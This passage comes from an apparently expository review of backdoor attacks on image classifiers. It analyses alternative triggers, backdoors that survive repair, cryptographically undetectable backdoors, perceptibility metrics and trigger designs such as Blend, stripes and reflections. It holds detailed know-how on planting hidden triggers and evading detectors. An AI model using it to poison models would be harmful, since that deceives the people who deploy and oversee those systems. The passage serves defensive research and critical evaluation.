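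$$\varphi_\alpha = \varphi(x) + \alpha\, s\, d$$

(The printed equation omits $s$, but the text defines it and uses it to describe the results.) The mean probability of the target class was about 7% at $\alpha = 0$ and rose along an S-shaped curve to about 90% at $\alpha = 0.6$ and nearly 100% at $\alpha = 1$. The probability varied considerably between images when $\alpha$ was between 0.3 and 0.7, but was high for all of them by $\alpha = 1$.

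A single average direction was therefore enough to change the answer on images of many different things. This fits the shift explanation well, at least for the one combination of network and trigger tested, but it doesn't establish that the direction is specific to the backdoor. Moving the features of a cat far enough towards the average airplane should also make a clean model answer "airplane". For comparison, Abad and colleagues could have moved features the same distance towards ordinary images of the target class, or in a random direction, but they report neither test.

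### Other patterns that reach the target class

If the answer depends on a shift in feature space, any change to the pixels that causes a similar shift should work. A CIFAR-10 image contains 3,072 numbers and the feature vector only 512, so many different images have nearly the same features. Abad and colleagues looked for such alternative triggers with a search that maximises

$$J(x) = \log p_t(x) + \beta\, \varphi(x) \cdot d$$

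while keeping every pixel within a fixed distance of its original value. The first term rewards a high probability for the target class, and the second, with weight $\beta$, rewards features that lie far along the backdoor direction. The search needs access to the model's weights and to the original trigger, which determines $d$.

With pixel changes of up to 32/255, about an eighth of the full range, the search moved between 63.44% and 100% of images into the target class, depending on the dataset, network and backdoor. It succeeded on every image for the CIFAR-10 model whose own WaNet trigger often failed. The search computes a new pattern for each image, and Abad and colleagues leave the search for one reusable alternative pattern to future work.

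We can't tell from these success rates how much of the success comes from the backdoor, because the attacks weren't also tried on clean models. Abad and colleagues tested their clean models only with the original trigger, and neither the main text nor the appendices report a targeted attack or the feature-guided search on a clean model. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* describes adversarial examples as widespread in classifiers, and targeted adversarial attacks often succeed on clean models. If the same search reached "airplane" on only 30% of images in a clean network, a rate of 98% in the backdoored one would be strong evidence of a shared backdoor mechanism, but it would be no evidence if the clean rate were also 98%.

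The second term of the search is meant to limit it to changes that work through the backdoor. In the road-sign example, these are easy to tell apart from ordinary adversarial changes. An ordinary adversarial example could raise the stop sign's digits feature from 1 to 5, which gives "speed limit" 10 points against 8 for "stop" and leaves the trigger feature at zero. In a real network, however, the backdoor direction and every successful targeted attack must both raise the target score, so they are likely to overlap somewhat even when the attack doesn't use the backdoor. At one point, Abad and colleagues define the "backdoor region" as every feature vector that the model assigns to the target class, which would also include the feature vector of a genuine airplane picture.

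In the paper's results with the 32/255 limit, a plain targeted attack that ignored the backdoor direction did at least as well as the guided search in all 12 ResNet-18 comparisons, so the guidance increased alignment with the direction but not the success rate. With changes of up to 8/255, the plain attack succeeded on 96.99% to 99.07% of CIFAR-10 images for three backdoors but on only 22.34% for Input-Aware, which computes a new trigger for each image. Backdoor training evidently affects how easy the target class is to reach, but without a clean model for comparison, it isn't clear whether three of the backdoors made it easier or the fourth made it harder.

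Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020) give better evidence for alternative triggers in *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*. They made a version of the poisoned classifier that was resistant to small disturbances, then generated adversarial examples for it. These images often contained patches of colour related to the original trigger. A person then picked out a suspicious patch and tried it as a trigger on other images. On one five-class ImageNet model, the best patch succeeded 89.20% of the time, compared with 72.60% for the original trigger.

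In a small user study by Sun and colleagues, five people with basic knowledge of machine learning used the method on a mix of clean and poisoned classifiers. Their patches succeeded on 97% of images in the poisoned classifiers and 6% in the clean ones, compared with 8% and 3% for randomly chosen patches. Ordinary weaknesses are unlikely to explain the gap between 97% and 6%, so there is good reason to think that this kind of backdoor has alternative triggers and that people can find them without knowing the original. The study covered only patch triggers, and Sun and colleagues say that their method can't be applied directly to backdoors that warp or blend the whole image.

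### What remains after repair

If many patterns activate a backdoor, a repair that stops the original trigger may not stop the others. Abad and colleagues tested two repair methods on CIFAR-10 models. BAN retrains the model on clean data while disturbing its neurons in ways that would expose a backdoor. NAD retrains the model to match the internal attention patterns of a clean one. The table gives the success rates after each repair.

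| Backdoor | Original trigger after BAN | Alternative patterns after BAN | Original trigger after NAD | Alternative patterns after NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 11.73% | 80.88% | 8.92% | 63.38% |
| WaNet | 8.58% | 81.96% | 10.37% | 68.06% |
| Blend | 9.44% | 87.48% | 7.86% | 79.11% |
| Input-Aware | 21.13% | 74.22% | 10.43% | 85.02% |

Chance is about 10% here, so both repairs nearly disabled the original triggers, except for Input-Aware after BAN. Abad and colleagues conclude that the backdoor survived. But the alternative patterns come from a new search on the repaired model, and again there is no clean model for comparison. Rates of 63% to 87% could reflect traces of the backdoor, ordinary adversarial weaknesses or a mixture. The right control would be a clean network put through the same repair, since retraining can change how easily any network is fooled.

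In another experiment, they retrained the models on correctly labelled images containing alternative patterns. The pattern search still succeeded on 97.24% of images for the retrained BadNets model. They think this shows that the backdoor covers a broad region where the search can always find another pattern. Ordinary adversarial examples could also produce this result, because training briefly on one set of altered images doesn't necessarily protect a model against newly computed ones.

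There is separate evidence that repairing a model can leave a backdoor partly in place. *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (Zhu, Liang and Wu, 2024) measured the responses of backdoor-related neurons on a scale where a clean model scores 0 and the original backdoored model scores 1. Repaired models still scored high after the original trigger had almost stopped working.

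Abad and colleagues also conclude that detection should be easier than people had assumed, because a defender only needs to find some pattern that activates the backdoor. This is true of patches like those in the user study, but less convincing for their own search, which needs the original trigger to compute the backdoor direction. A defender without the trigger can run a plain targeted attack, but can't tell whether the resulting pattern uses a backdoor.

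### Backdoors that need a key

Sun and colleagues argue that the backdoor in a poisoned classifier isn't secret, because anyone with access to the model can find a trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* proves that some backdoors are secret in a very strong sense. The attacker in that paper doesn't rely on a shortcut that the network learns from poisoned images.

One design uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but nobody without the secret key can forge one in a practical amount of time. The attacker treats one part of every input as a message and another part as its signature. A checking procedure runs beside the ordinary classifier and overrides its output if the signature is valid, much like the second network in the BadNets sketch. In the paper's example,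 a bank uses the classifier to approve loans, and the attacker hides a trigger in the last few digits of the requested amount.

Ordinary inputs almost never contain a valid signature, so clean accuracy stays the same. Without the secret key, no efficient search can find an input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. Seeing other people's triggered inputs doesn't help, because each signature is valid only for its own message. The guarantee covers only the trigger, so somebody who examines the model's weights might still recognise the procedure that checks signatures.

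A second design hides the backdoor from people who have the weights and the training data as well. It applies to a simple network with one hidden layer, whose answer is the sign of a weighted sum of cosines:

$$h(x) = \operatorname{sgn}\Big(\sum_i w_i \cos\big(2\pi(g_i \cdot x + b_i)\big)\Big)$$

An honest developer draws the numbers in each $g_i$ at random, but the attacker draws them from a distribution that looks random and has a hidden structure. Because of this structure, adding a secret vector $k$ to any input $x$ changes every $g_i \cdot x$ by about one half plus a whole number, and the whole number doesn't affect the cosine. Since $\cos(2\pi(u + \tfrac12)) = -\cos(2\pi u)$, a feature of 0.81 becomes about −0.81. All the features change sign, so their sum does too, and the model gives the opposite answer.

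In this backdoor, a small change overrides the input by reversing all the evidence in it, whereas a learned shortcut adds stronger evidence. The proof assumes that no efficient algorithm can solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Many cryptographers rely on similar assumptions. However, the same vector works on every input, so anyone who obtains an image and its triggered version can recover the trigger by subtracting one from the other. The paper also leaves open whether the backdoor would survive further training of the hidden layer, which developers normally train.

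The search results and the cryptographic results can both be true because they make different assumptions. Abad and colleagues and Sun and colleagues studied backdoors that networks had learned from poisoned data. Nothing in that training made other triggers hard to find. The cryptographic attacker makes triggers hard to find by adding a signature check or choosing the network's random numbers. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors* suggests that poisoned data would probably leave detectable traces. Its guarantees hold only against searchers with limited computing power and, in the cosine design, only against those who have never seen a triggered input beside its original.

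The results also differ in what counts as a trigger. In the signature design, other triggers exist because other messages also have valid signatures, but finding them without the key is infeasible. The design also leaves the original classifier's ordinary adversarial examples in place, so a targeted attack could succeed on nearly every image without using the backdoor. For the cosine design, even comparing the network with an honestly trained one wouldn't reveal the backdoor. The proof rules out detection, so an efficient attack can't have noticeably different success rates on the two networks.

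## What imperceptible and non-obvious mean

The MITRE ATLAS entry allows a trigger to be either imperceptible or non-obvious. A trigger is imperceptible if people can't tell the altered input from an unaltered one under stated viewing or listening conditions. It is non-obvious if people can perceive the change but have no reason to find it suspicious. Researchers who call a trigger "stealthy" may also mean that detection software doesn't flag it.

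None of the three guarantees another. Zero-width characters are invisible on a screen, but a short script can find them by their Unicode numbers. The Post-it note in the BadNets experiment was in plain view, but a driver who noticed it probably wouldn't find it suspicious. BadBone's white square is just as visible and would look odder in the corner of a photograph, but a program that tests only the downloaded model misses the backdoor. People can also become suspicious without seeing the trigger. If an attacker hides an invisible pattern in a picture of a cat and labels it "airplane", anybody who looks through the training data can see the label is wrong.

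Whether software can detect a trigger also depends on which software is used. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *IU*, planted a faint trigger for each of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet and ran several detection programs on the result. They measured AUROC, the probability that a program rates a random triggered image as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. With 0.39% of the training images poisoned, one program scored 0.37 and another 0.75.

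With 0.16% of the data poisoned, the second program's score fell to 0.27, and Lin and colleagues call the attack undetectable at that rate. But a score of 0.27 means that the program usually rated the clean image as the more suspicious one, so it was still responding to some difference between clean and poisoned images. Reversing its ratings would give a score of 0.73, though a defender without examples of the trigger wouldn't know to do so.

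### PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS

Researchers often support a claim of invisibility with a computed score instead of asking people to look. The commonest is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR). Let $x$ be the original image and $x'$ the altered one, each a list of $N$ values from 0 to 255. The mean squared error (MSE) averages the squared differences, and PSNR puts the result on a logarithmic scale measured in decibels (dB):

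$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_i - x'_i)^2, \qquad \text{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\text{MSE}}$$

A higher PSNR means a smaller change, and every extra 10 dB means the MSE is ten times smaller. Identical images have an infinite PSNR.

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 1,024 pixels and three colour channels, so $N$ is 3,072. Suppose an attacker turns one black pixel white, which changes three values by 255 each. The squared differences add up to 195,075, so the MSE is 63.5 and the PSNR is 30.1 dB. If the attacker instead raises every value in the image by 8, the MSE is 64 and the PSNR is again 30.1 dB. The first change puts a white dot in a dark area, where it may stand out. The second makes the whole picture about 3% lighter, which few people would notice without the original beside it. The PSNR is almost the same for both because it depends only on the total squared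 change, not on where the changes are.

The structural similarity index (SSIM) takes some account of this. Yin, Arnaboldi and colleagues (2025), in *3S-Attack*, give the usual formula:

$$\text{SSIM}(x,x') = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_{x'} + C_1)(2\sigma_{xx'} + C_2)}{(\mu_x^2 + \mu_{x'}^2 + C_1)(\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_{x'}^2 + C_2)}$$

Here $\mu$ is an image's mean brightness, $\sigma^2$ is its variance (a measure of contrast), and $\sigma_{xx'}$ is the covariance, which is high when the two images are light and dark in the same places. $C_1$ and $C_2$ are small constants that prevent division by zero, commonly 6.5 and 58.5 for pixel values up to 255. Identical images score 1. Software usually applies the formula to many small windows and averages the results.

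For example, suppose a plain grey image has every value at 100 except for one black pixel, and the formula is applied to sixteen separate blocks of 8 by 8 pixels. Turning the black pixel white lowers the SSIM to 0.89, while raising every value by 8 lowers it only to 0.997. So SSIM distinguishes two changes that have the same PSNR. But SSIM can also exaggerate a small change. If every value in an entirely black image rises from 0 to 8, the SSIM drops to 0.09, even though the image would still look almost black.

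Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) compares the images inside a neural network. Both go through a network trained on ordinary photographs, and the score adds up the differences between their features:

$$\text{LPIPS}(x,x') = \sum_l \frac{1}{H_l W_l}\sum_{i,j}\big\lVert a_l \odot \big(\hat\varphi^{\,l}_{ij}(x) - \hat\varphi^{\,l}_{ij}(x')\big)\big\rVert_2^2$$

Each layer $l$ produces a grid of $H_l$ by $W_l$ positions, and $\hat\varphi^{\,l}_{ij}$ is the list of features at one position, scaled to length 1. The weights $a_l$ multiply the features one by one and were fitted to people's judgements about which of two distorted image patches looked more like the original. Identical images have an LPIPS score of 0, and higher scores mean a larger difference.

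A score also depends on the attack's settings, so the name of an attack isn't enough to tell a reader how visible it is. Yin and colleagues report a PSNR of 20.06 dB on CIFAR-10 for BppAttack, which reduces the number of colours in an image. Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026), in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, report 40.5 dB for the same attack and dataset, which means an MSE about 110 times smaller. The two teams may have reduced the colours by different amounts. Simple rounding to 32 evenly spaced levels per channel would give about 40.6 dB, and to 4 levels about 20.3 dB.

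### Fainter triggers and attack success

Lin and colleagues built the PSNR into the training of their triggers. A network generates one pattern for each target class, and training adjusts the network to reduce the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\beta)\max(0,\; p - \text{PSNR}) + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}}$$

The first part penalises a pattern only when its PSNR is below a limit $p$, so there is no reward for making the pattern fainter once the PSNR is above $p$. The second is small when a publicly available model, trained on clean data, assigns the altered image to the target class.

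They tried five limits with 0.62% of the training images poisoned, or eight images per class. (The caption of the success-rate table has 0.062%, but another table gives the same 91.3% at 0.62%.) They compared IU with Univ, an earlier attack that also targets every class.

| Trigger | SSIM | LPIPS | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| IU, limit 26 dB | 0.694 | 0.414 | 93.1% |
| IU, limit 28 dB | 0.785 | 0.319 | 92.0% |
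| IU, limit 30 dB | 0.895 | 0.280 | 91.3% |
| IU, limit 32 dB | 0.897 | 0.235 | 83.4% |
| IU, limit 34 dB | 0.906 | 0.191 | 82.0% |
| Univ, measured at 19.3 dB | 0.824 | 0.297 | 92.9% |

When the limit rises from 26 to 34 dB, values typically change by about 5 levels instead of about 13 (root mean square), and attack success falls by 11 percentage points. Most of that drop occurs between 30 and 32 dB.

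How much the attack success rate (ASR) drops when triggers are made less perceptible also depends heavily on how the attacker designs them. IU links similar classes so that their triggers reinforce each other during training. Without these links, the ASR fell from 83.9% at 26 dB to 1.1% at 34 dB.

Tajalli and colleagues found almost no such trade-off when they compared different attacks. BppAttack made some of the smallest changes to the image and still reached an ASR of 99.8% on CIFAR-10. The IU result came from weakening one kind of pattern, while this comparison is between different kinds, so the two findings are compatible. BppAttack also needs more from the attacker, who has to control the training process. Tajalli and colleagues say that its trigger is hard for a model to learn from few examples, and when they poisoned only 0.3% of Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes,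 the ASR was 4.72%. So a fainter trigger can require the attacker to poison more of the training data, even when it doesn't lower the ASR.

### Where to draw the line

Lin and colleagues chose a PSNR of 30 dB as their main setting because most other attacks described as invisible fall between 26 and 34 dB, which is a convention among researchers, not a limit of human vision. They acknowledge that a small printed picture can hide a trigger, and they provide enlarged versions in which they say it remains imperceptible. But they report no test with viewers, and they describe their own 28 dB trigger as "minimally visible".

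Which trigger ranks as less visible in the table also depends on the score. Lin and colleagues call the Univ trigger "visibly intrusive". IU at 26 dB has a much better PSNR than Univ but worse SSIM and LPIPS scores. At 30 dB, IU is better on all three scores, but its LPIPS is 0.280 and Univ's is 0.297, so an LPIPS threshold would have to fall between those two values to accept IU as imperceptible and reject Univ.

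Comparing triggers of different kinds makes it even harder to set a threshold. These are some of Tajalli and colleagues' measurements on Imagenette, a set of photographs that they reduced to 80 by 80 pixels:

| Attack | Kind of trigger | Largest change, share of full range | PSNR (dB) | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BppAttack | fewer colours | 2% | 40.6 | 0.983 | 0.002 |
| WaNet | warped image | 19% | 33.3 | 0.981 | 0.014 |
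| Grond | computed pattern | 4% | 31.6 | 0.882 | 0.048 |
| BadNets | patch | 88% | 26.0 | 0.981 | 0.015 |
| Blend | second image mixed in | 20% | 20.0 | 0.697 | 0.203 |
| Narcissus | computed pattern | 19% | 15.0 | 0.615 | 0.428 |

The BadNets patch is plainly visible, yet its SSIM is the same as that of WaNet, which is meant to be imperceptible, and its LPIPS is almost the same. Both scores average over the whole image, and a small patch leaves most of the image untouched. Grond never changes a value by more than about 4% of the range, but it changes values over a wide area, so its SSIM and LPIPS are worse than those of the patch. If an LPIPS threshold is loose enough for Grond to qualify as imperceptible, the BadNets patch qualifies too. The largest change to any single value does distinguish the patch, but it is about the same for WaNet and Blend, even though Blend's other scores are much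 worse.

Limits on how far each pixel may change can also be loose. If every value changed by the full 32 levels that Abad and colleagues allowed in their search for alternative triggers, the PSNR would be 18.0 dB, which is lower than that of the trigger Lin and colleagues call intrusive. The actual patterns probably don't change every value by that much, but the limit alone doesn't guarantee that they are invisible. With a limit of 8 levels, the PSNR can't fall below 30.1 dB. Abad and colleagues call the patterns "perceptually distinct" from the original trigger, which only means that the two look different.

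Visibility measurements also depend on which images researchers choose, because some attacks use a weaker trigger in the training data than at inference. On CIFAR-10, Tajalli and colleagues measured a PSNR of 28.7 dB for the poisoned training images of Adap-Patch, an attack that uses several patches, but only 18.2 dB for its triggered test images. Someone inspecting the training set would therefore see a much fainter trigger than someone watching the finished model's inputs.

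### Human inspection tests

The direct way to find out whether people can see a trigger is to ask them. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (Xiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test for InvLBA, an attack that hides its trigger in training images made by an image generator. Twenty participants looked at groups of five images, one with the trigger and four without, and were asked which one was altered. The test used 200 groups for each of three datasets. The researchers told the participants beforehand what backdoor triggers typically look like.

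A person guessing at random would pick the wrong image 80% of the time. Participants were wrong 80.78% of the time on small CIFAR-10 images, 80.43% on ImageNet images and 79.45% on pictures of cars. Xiang and colleagues conclude that these results are statistically indistinguishable from guessing, though they don't report a significance calculation for the test.

A rough calculation supports them. The percentages are too finely divided to come from 200 answers, which could only give multiples of 0.5%, but all three fit 4,000 answers, as if each of the 20 people judged all 200 groups. With 4,000 independent guesses, the standard error would be

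$$\sqrt{\frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{4000}} \approx 0.6 \text{ percentage points}$$

All three results are within about 1.25 standard errors of 80%. The real uncertainty is probably somewhat larger, because answers from the same person or about the same images aren't fully independent.

The test is therefore quite sensitive for the average participant. It is less informative about unusually observant people, because only 20 people took part and the published figures are averages. If 19 people guessed and one identified the altered image 40% of the time, the participants would be wrong 79% of the time on average, which is close to the result for cars. Individual scores would show whether there was such a person, because someone who was guessing would be very unlikely to get 40% of 200 groups right.

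Xiang and colleagues do not report the viewing time or magnification. At its actual size on a monitor with about 100 pixels per inch, a CIFAR-10 image is 8 millimetres wide, and people could easily miss details that they would see if the image filled the screen. Viewing time also affects what people notice. A worker who checks thousands of images may spend a second on each, while an investigator may spend several minutes on one.

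Xiang and colleagues also don't say whether the unaltered version of the triggered image was among the other four. If it wasn't, participants had to judge whether an image looked odd on its own, which is harder than comparing two versions of it. Switching quickly between the two versions can make even a slight change in brightness visible as a flicker. The test resembles ordinary use, since the person who runs a model usually receives only the triggered input. It is less relevant to an altered copy of a public dataset, because a defender could compare the copy with the published images, by eye or with a program. Xiang and colleagues also point out that generated images contain flaws that help to hide the trigger, so the result may not carry over to real photographs.

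An invisible trigger is little use to an attacker if it doesn't work. InvLBA's attack success rate was 98.27% on the CIFAR-10 images and 72.44% on the ImageNet images, but only 39.91% on the car images.

This kind of test can't show whether a trigger is non-obvious. People asked to find the odd one out would pick the stop sign with the Post-it note immediately, even if none of them would have found it suspicious on the road. A fairer test would give people an ordinary task, such as describing road scenes, without mentioning attacks, and ask them afterwards whether anything seemed wrong. The result would depend on the setting as well as the trigger, because a sticker that attracts no attention on a street sign might look odd on a medical scan.

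### Footprints in the image, the features and the weights

Tajalli and colleagues examined whether a trigger that barely changes the image also leaves little trace inside the model. They call any measurable difference between clean and backdoored behaviour a footprint, and measured footprints in the input, feature space and the model's parameters. The study covers ten attacks, four datasets and three network designs, but the main comparison uses only ResNet18, the only design on which they could run all ten attacks.

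The input footprint comes from scores such as PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS. The feature footprint measures how far triggered images lie from clean ones in feature space. The parameter footprint measures how much the backdoor depends on a few unusually sensitive channels, which are groups of neurons that respond to the same pattern in different parts of an image. Because these scores have different units, Tajalli and colleagues ranked each one within its dataset, from 0 for the smallest to 1 for the largest, and averaged the ranks.

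| Attack | Input | Features | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| BppAttack | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| DFBA | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| WaNet | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| BadNets | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Grond | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Adap-Patch | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| Blend | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| Adap-Blend | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| DFST | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| Narcissus | 0.89 | 0.37 | 0.38 |

BppAttack changes the image least but ranks high in both of the other columns. The silhouette score, a feature measure, is near 1 when poisoned and clean images form separate groups and near 0 when they are mixed together. On CIFAR-10, BppAttack scored 0.50. Adap-Patch's patches are much easier to see, but it scored only 0.05, so its poisoned images were better hidden in feature space. The attack still succeeded on 92.2% of images in that run.

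How triggers work may explain why no attack had the smallest footprint everywhere. The smaller the change to the pixels, the more the network has to amplify it to change the answer, which can require very sensitive channels. Grond limits the channels' sensitivity during training, so the trigger itself has to contribute more to changing the answer. Adap-Patch keeps triggered images close to ordinary ones in feature space. This leaves a smaller shift to change the answer, and the attack often fails. Only two of its eight training configurations reached an ASR of 60%.

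The statistics support part of this explanation. Tajalli and colleagues calculated rank correlations between the scores across 76 combinations of attack, dataset and poisoning rate. Pairs of input scores had an average correlation of 0.66, so they usually ranked the attacks in a similar order. Pairs of one input score and one parameter score had an average correlation of −0.24, which would fit a trade-off, but the 95% confidence interval (−0.41 to 0.07) includes zero. This is good evidence that a small change to the image doesn't imply a small footprint in the model, but weaker evidence that making one smaller makes the other larger.

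The study doesn't rule out a trigger with small footprints everywhere. Its ranks only compare these ten attacks with each other, and the attackers' aims and levels of access differ. Grond comes closest to this, with a worst rank of 0.42. Yin and colleagues designed 3S-Attack to be hard to detect in an image's pixels, frequencies and features at once, but it isn't among the ten.

A low score can also be misleading. One of the parameter measures is an upper limit on how much a single channel can amplify a change. Tajalli and colleagues treat zero as the ideal score for the attacker. On CIFAR-10, the clean model scored 6.09, DFBA 17.8 and Grond 3.60. At the higher poisoning rates, Grond scored below the clean model on three of the four datasets. A defender who knew the normal range might find an unusually low value as suspicious as a high one, although this measure varies by about 17% between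 training runs.

In other cases, the footprint is small because the attack failed. On the transformer network ViT-Small, BppAttack had the smallest values on both feature measures of all the attacks, but its ASR was only 3.47%.

These footprints help researchers who already know the attack, but a defender could calculate few of them. Every input score requires both the original image and the triggered one. Of the measures Tajalli and colleagues used, only the limit on channel amplification can be calculated from the model's weights alone.

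## Fixed patterns added to an image

The simplest image triggers put the same pattern on every image. Yu and colleagues write the BadNets patch with a formula that also covers blended images. It applies to each pixel separately:

$$T(x) = (1-m)\,x + m\,p$$

Here $x$ is the pixel's original value, $p$ is the pattern's value at the same position, and $m$ is the pattern's opacity there, from 0 (transparent) to 1 (solid). A patch has $m = 1$ in a small area and $m = 0$ elsewhere, while a blend has a small $m$ everywhere. If a pixel is 200, the pattern is 40 and the opacity is 0.1, the new value is 0.9 × 200 + 0.1 × 40 = 184.

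The change equals $m(p - x)$, so it depends on the picture as well as the pattern. In this example, a pixel that is already 40 stays at 40. Blending also fades the original picture slightly. Some attacks avoid this by adding a signal $v$ to the image, so that $T(x) = x + v$, and clipping the result to the range 0 to 255.

### Blended images

*Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) introduced Blend in an attack on face recognition. The experiments used about 600,000 video frames of 1,283 people. The attacker knew neither the model nor its training data and could only add a few images, labelled with the target person's name, to the training set. The two patterns blended into images were a Hello Kitty cartoon and random noise.

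At an opacity of 0.2, Chen and colleagues could clearly see the cartoon, like a watermark, but found the noise hard to notice. They also varied the opacity between training and inference. These are some of the attack success rates for the noise pattern:

| Opacity in training | Poisoned images | Inference at 0.1 | Inference at 0.2 | Inference at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 115 | 3.38% | 38.48% | 68.88% |
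| 0.1 | 577 | 27.96% | 85.92% | 99.87% |
| 0.2 | 115 | 1.83% | 53.74% | 97.43% |
| 0.2 | 577 | 6.80% | 75.02% | 99.97% |

Accuracy on clean faces stayed within 0.4 percentage points of the 97.83% achieved by a model without the backdoor. Other patterns never activated the backdoor, so the model had learned to respond to this particular pattern rather than to any blended pattern.

Chen and colleagues emphasise that 115 poisoned images were enough for a success rate above 97%. That rate requires an opacity of 0.5 at inference, which means noise makes up half of every pixel's value. At an opacity of 0.2, used for the pattern they call hard to notice, the same model gave the target label to only 53.74% of images.

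The number of poisoned images an attacker needs also depends on the network. In another test, Chen and colleagues took a network already trained on clean faces and retrained only its last layer. With the cartoon, the attack needed 1,154 poisoned images to reach 92.70%, but with the noise it reached 99.86% with 11. The earlier layers could not adapt to the pattern, so they presumably already responded to the noise in a way that the last layer could use.

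Blend's main weakness is that the attacker has to change the whole image. This is easy when editing a file but much harder when standing in front of a camera, so Chen and colleagues also tried glasses as triggers.

Blend still works well on current benchmarks. With 5% of the training images poisoned, Tajalli and colleagues measured success rates of 98.9% to 99.8% on their four datasets. At 0.3%, Blend's success rate fell to 94.8% on CIFAR-10 and 73.5% on Imagenette, compared with 100% and 86.7% for the BadNets patch. Blend also reached 98.96% on the transformer network, compared with 22.12% for WaNet. However, its visibility scores were among the worse ones in that study.

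### Sinusoidal stripes

Chen and colleagues labeled their poisoned face images with the wrong names, which could reveal the attack. Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, added a signal only to training images that already belonged to the target class, so every altered image still had its correct label. At inference, they added the signal to images of other classes.

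For road signs, the signal was a wave running across the picture:

$$v(i,j) = \Delta \sin\!\left(\frac{2\pi j f}{w}\right)$$

Here $i$ and $j$ are the pixel's row and column, $w$ is the width of the image, $f$ is the number of waves across it and $\Delta$ is the strength. Barni and colleagues used $f = 6$ and $\Delta = 20$ on images 32 pixels wide, so each wave is about five pixels wide and raises or lowers pixel values by up to 20 levels. The result is faint vertical stripes, which Barni and colleagues describe as almost invisible. The mean squared error is $\Delta^2/2 = 200$, which gives a PSNR of 25.1 dB.

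One attack on handwritten digit recognition uses a ramp that gradually brightens the dark background from left to right. People have difficulty seeing a ramp on a plain background, but in tests of the attack, the network had difficulty detecting it in detailed pictures of road signs.

Clean-label attacks are harder because the model can learn to classify the altered images without using the trigger. The shape of a handwritten 4 is enough to identify it, so the training error soon becomes small whether or not the model uses the ramp. Barni and colleagues therefore had to alter a large share of the target class. When they added a ramp of strength 30 to 20% of the 4s, the model classified only 23% of other digits as 4s once the ramp was added at inference. Altering 40% of the 4s, or about 4% of the whole training set, raised this to 69%. Doubling the ramp's strength at inference raised it to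 88%.

The stripes worked less consistently on road signs. Across four target signs, the success rate ranged from 26% to 73% with the weakest stripes tested at inference and from 78% to 93% with the strongest. These figures overstate the overall success rate because they average only the seven most easily attacked of the 15 other classes.

The main weakness of stripes is their regularity. People can see them on plain surfaces, and anyone who knows their spacing and strength can subtract them.

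### Simulated reflections

Liu, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Reflection Backdoor*, chose a pattern that people already expect in photographs. Their attack, Refool, makes a picture look as if the camera took it through glass that reflects another scene:

$$T(x) = x + r \otimes k$$

Here $r$ is a second photograph, and $\otimes$ is a convolution, which replaces each pixel with a weighted sum of the pixels around it. The weights $k$ determine the kind of reflection. A single weight between 0.05 and 0.4 gives a faint, sharp copy of $r$. Weights that fall off smoothly from a centre give a blurred copy, as when the camera focuses on the scene behind the glass. Two weights a few pixels apart give the double image that thick glass produces.

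Refool's pattern is only loosely fixed, because the attacker adds a random photograph from a prepared set of 200 to each image as a reflection. Liu and colleagues chose the set from 5,000 ordinary photographs. They repeatedly trained models with different selections and kept the photographs that moved the most validation images into the target class. They made the selection using German road signs, then used the same photographs to attack models trained on other datasets.

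Refool is a clean-label attack. Liu and colleagues altered 20% of the images in the target class, or 0.57% to 3.27% of all training images. The attack success rate ranged from 75.16% to 91.70% across five datasets, and clean accuracy fell by less than three percentage points.

People can see these reflections, so the trigger is non-obvious at best. On road signs, the average PSNR was 25.0 dB, about the same as for the stripes. Whether the reflections look suspicious depends on the scene, because a reflection looks natural over a shop display but odd over a sign in an open field.

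The variety of the reflections makes them harder to remove. Liu and colleagues tested how well a defender who knew the kind of trigger could remove it. Subtracting the known stripes lowered the success rate of Barni and colleagues' attack from 73.26% to 17.29%, while a program for removing reflections lowered Refool's only from 91.67% to 85.01%.

Refool's success depends heavily on the images and the network. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attack through Frequency Domain*, measured a success rate of only 56.52% on the German road signs, where Liu and colleagues had reported 91.67%. Liu and colleagues had discarded signs smaller than 100 pixels, but Wang and colleagues used images of 32 by 32 pixels, which leave little room for the details of a reflection. They also used a different network, so image size may not be the only reason for the difference. If the model learns to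 respond to reflections in general, a genuine photograph taken through a window could also accidentally activate the backdoor and make the model's owner suspicious.

### Images as sums of waves

A computer can represent an image as pixels or as a sum of waves. The discrete cosine transform (DCT), which JPEG compression uses, rewrites a row of $N$ pixels as a sum of $N$ cosine waves. The slowest wave is flat and sets the row's average brightness, while the fastest rises and falls at almost every pixel. Each wave has a coefficient that gives its strength, and together the coefficients describe the row in the frequency domain.

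Low frequencies describe large smooth areas such as the sky, while high frequencies describe edges, fine texture and noise. Each wave in an image has a vertical and a horizontal frequency, so a block of 32 by 32 pixels has 1,024 coefficients.

Changing one coefficient changes the whole block a little. Suppose a row has four pixels, each with the value 100. Adding 10 to the coefficient of the fastest wave changes them to 102.7, 93.5, 106.5 and 97.3. In a larger block, the same change spreads over more pixels, so each changes less.

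### Patterns added in the frequency domain

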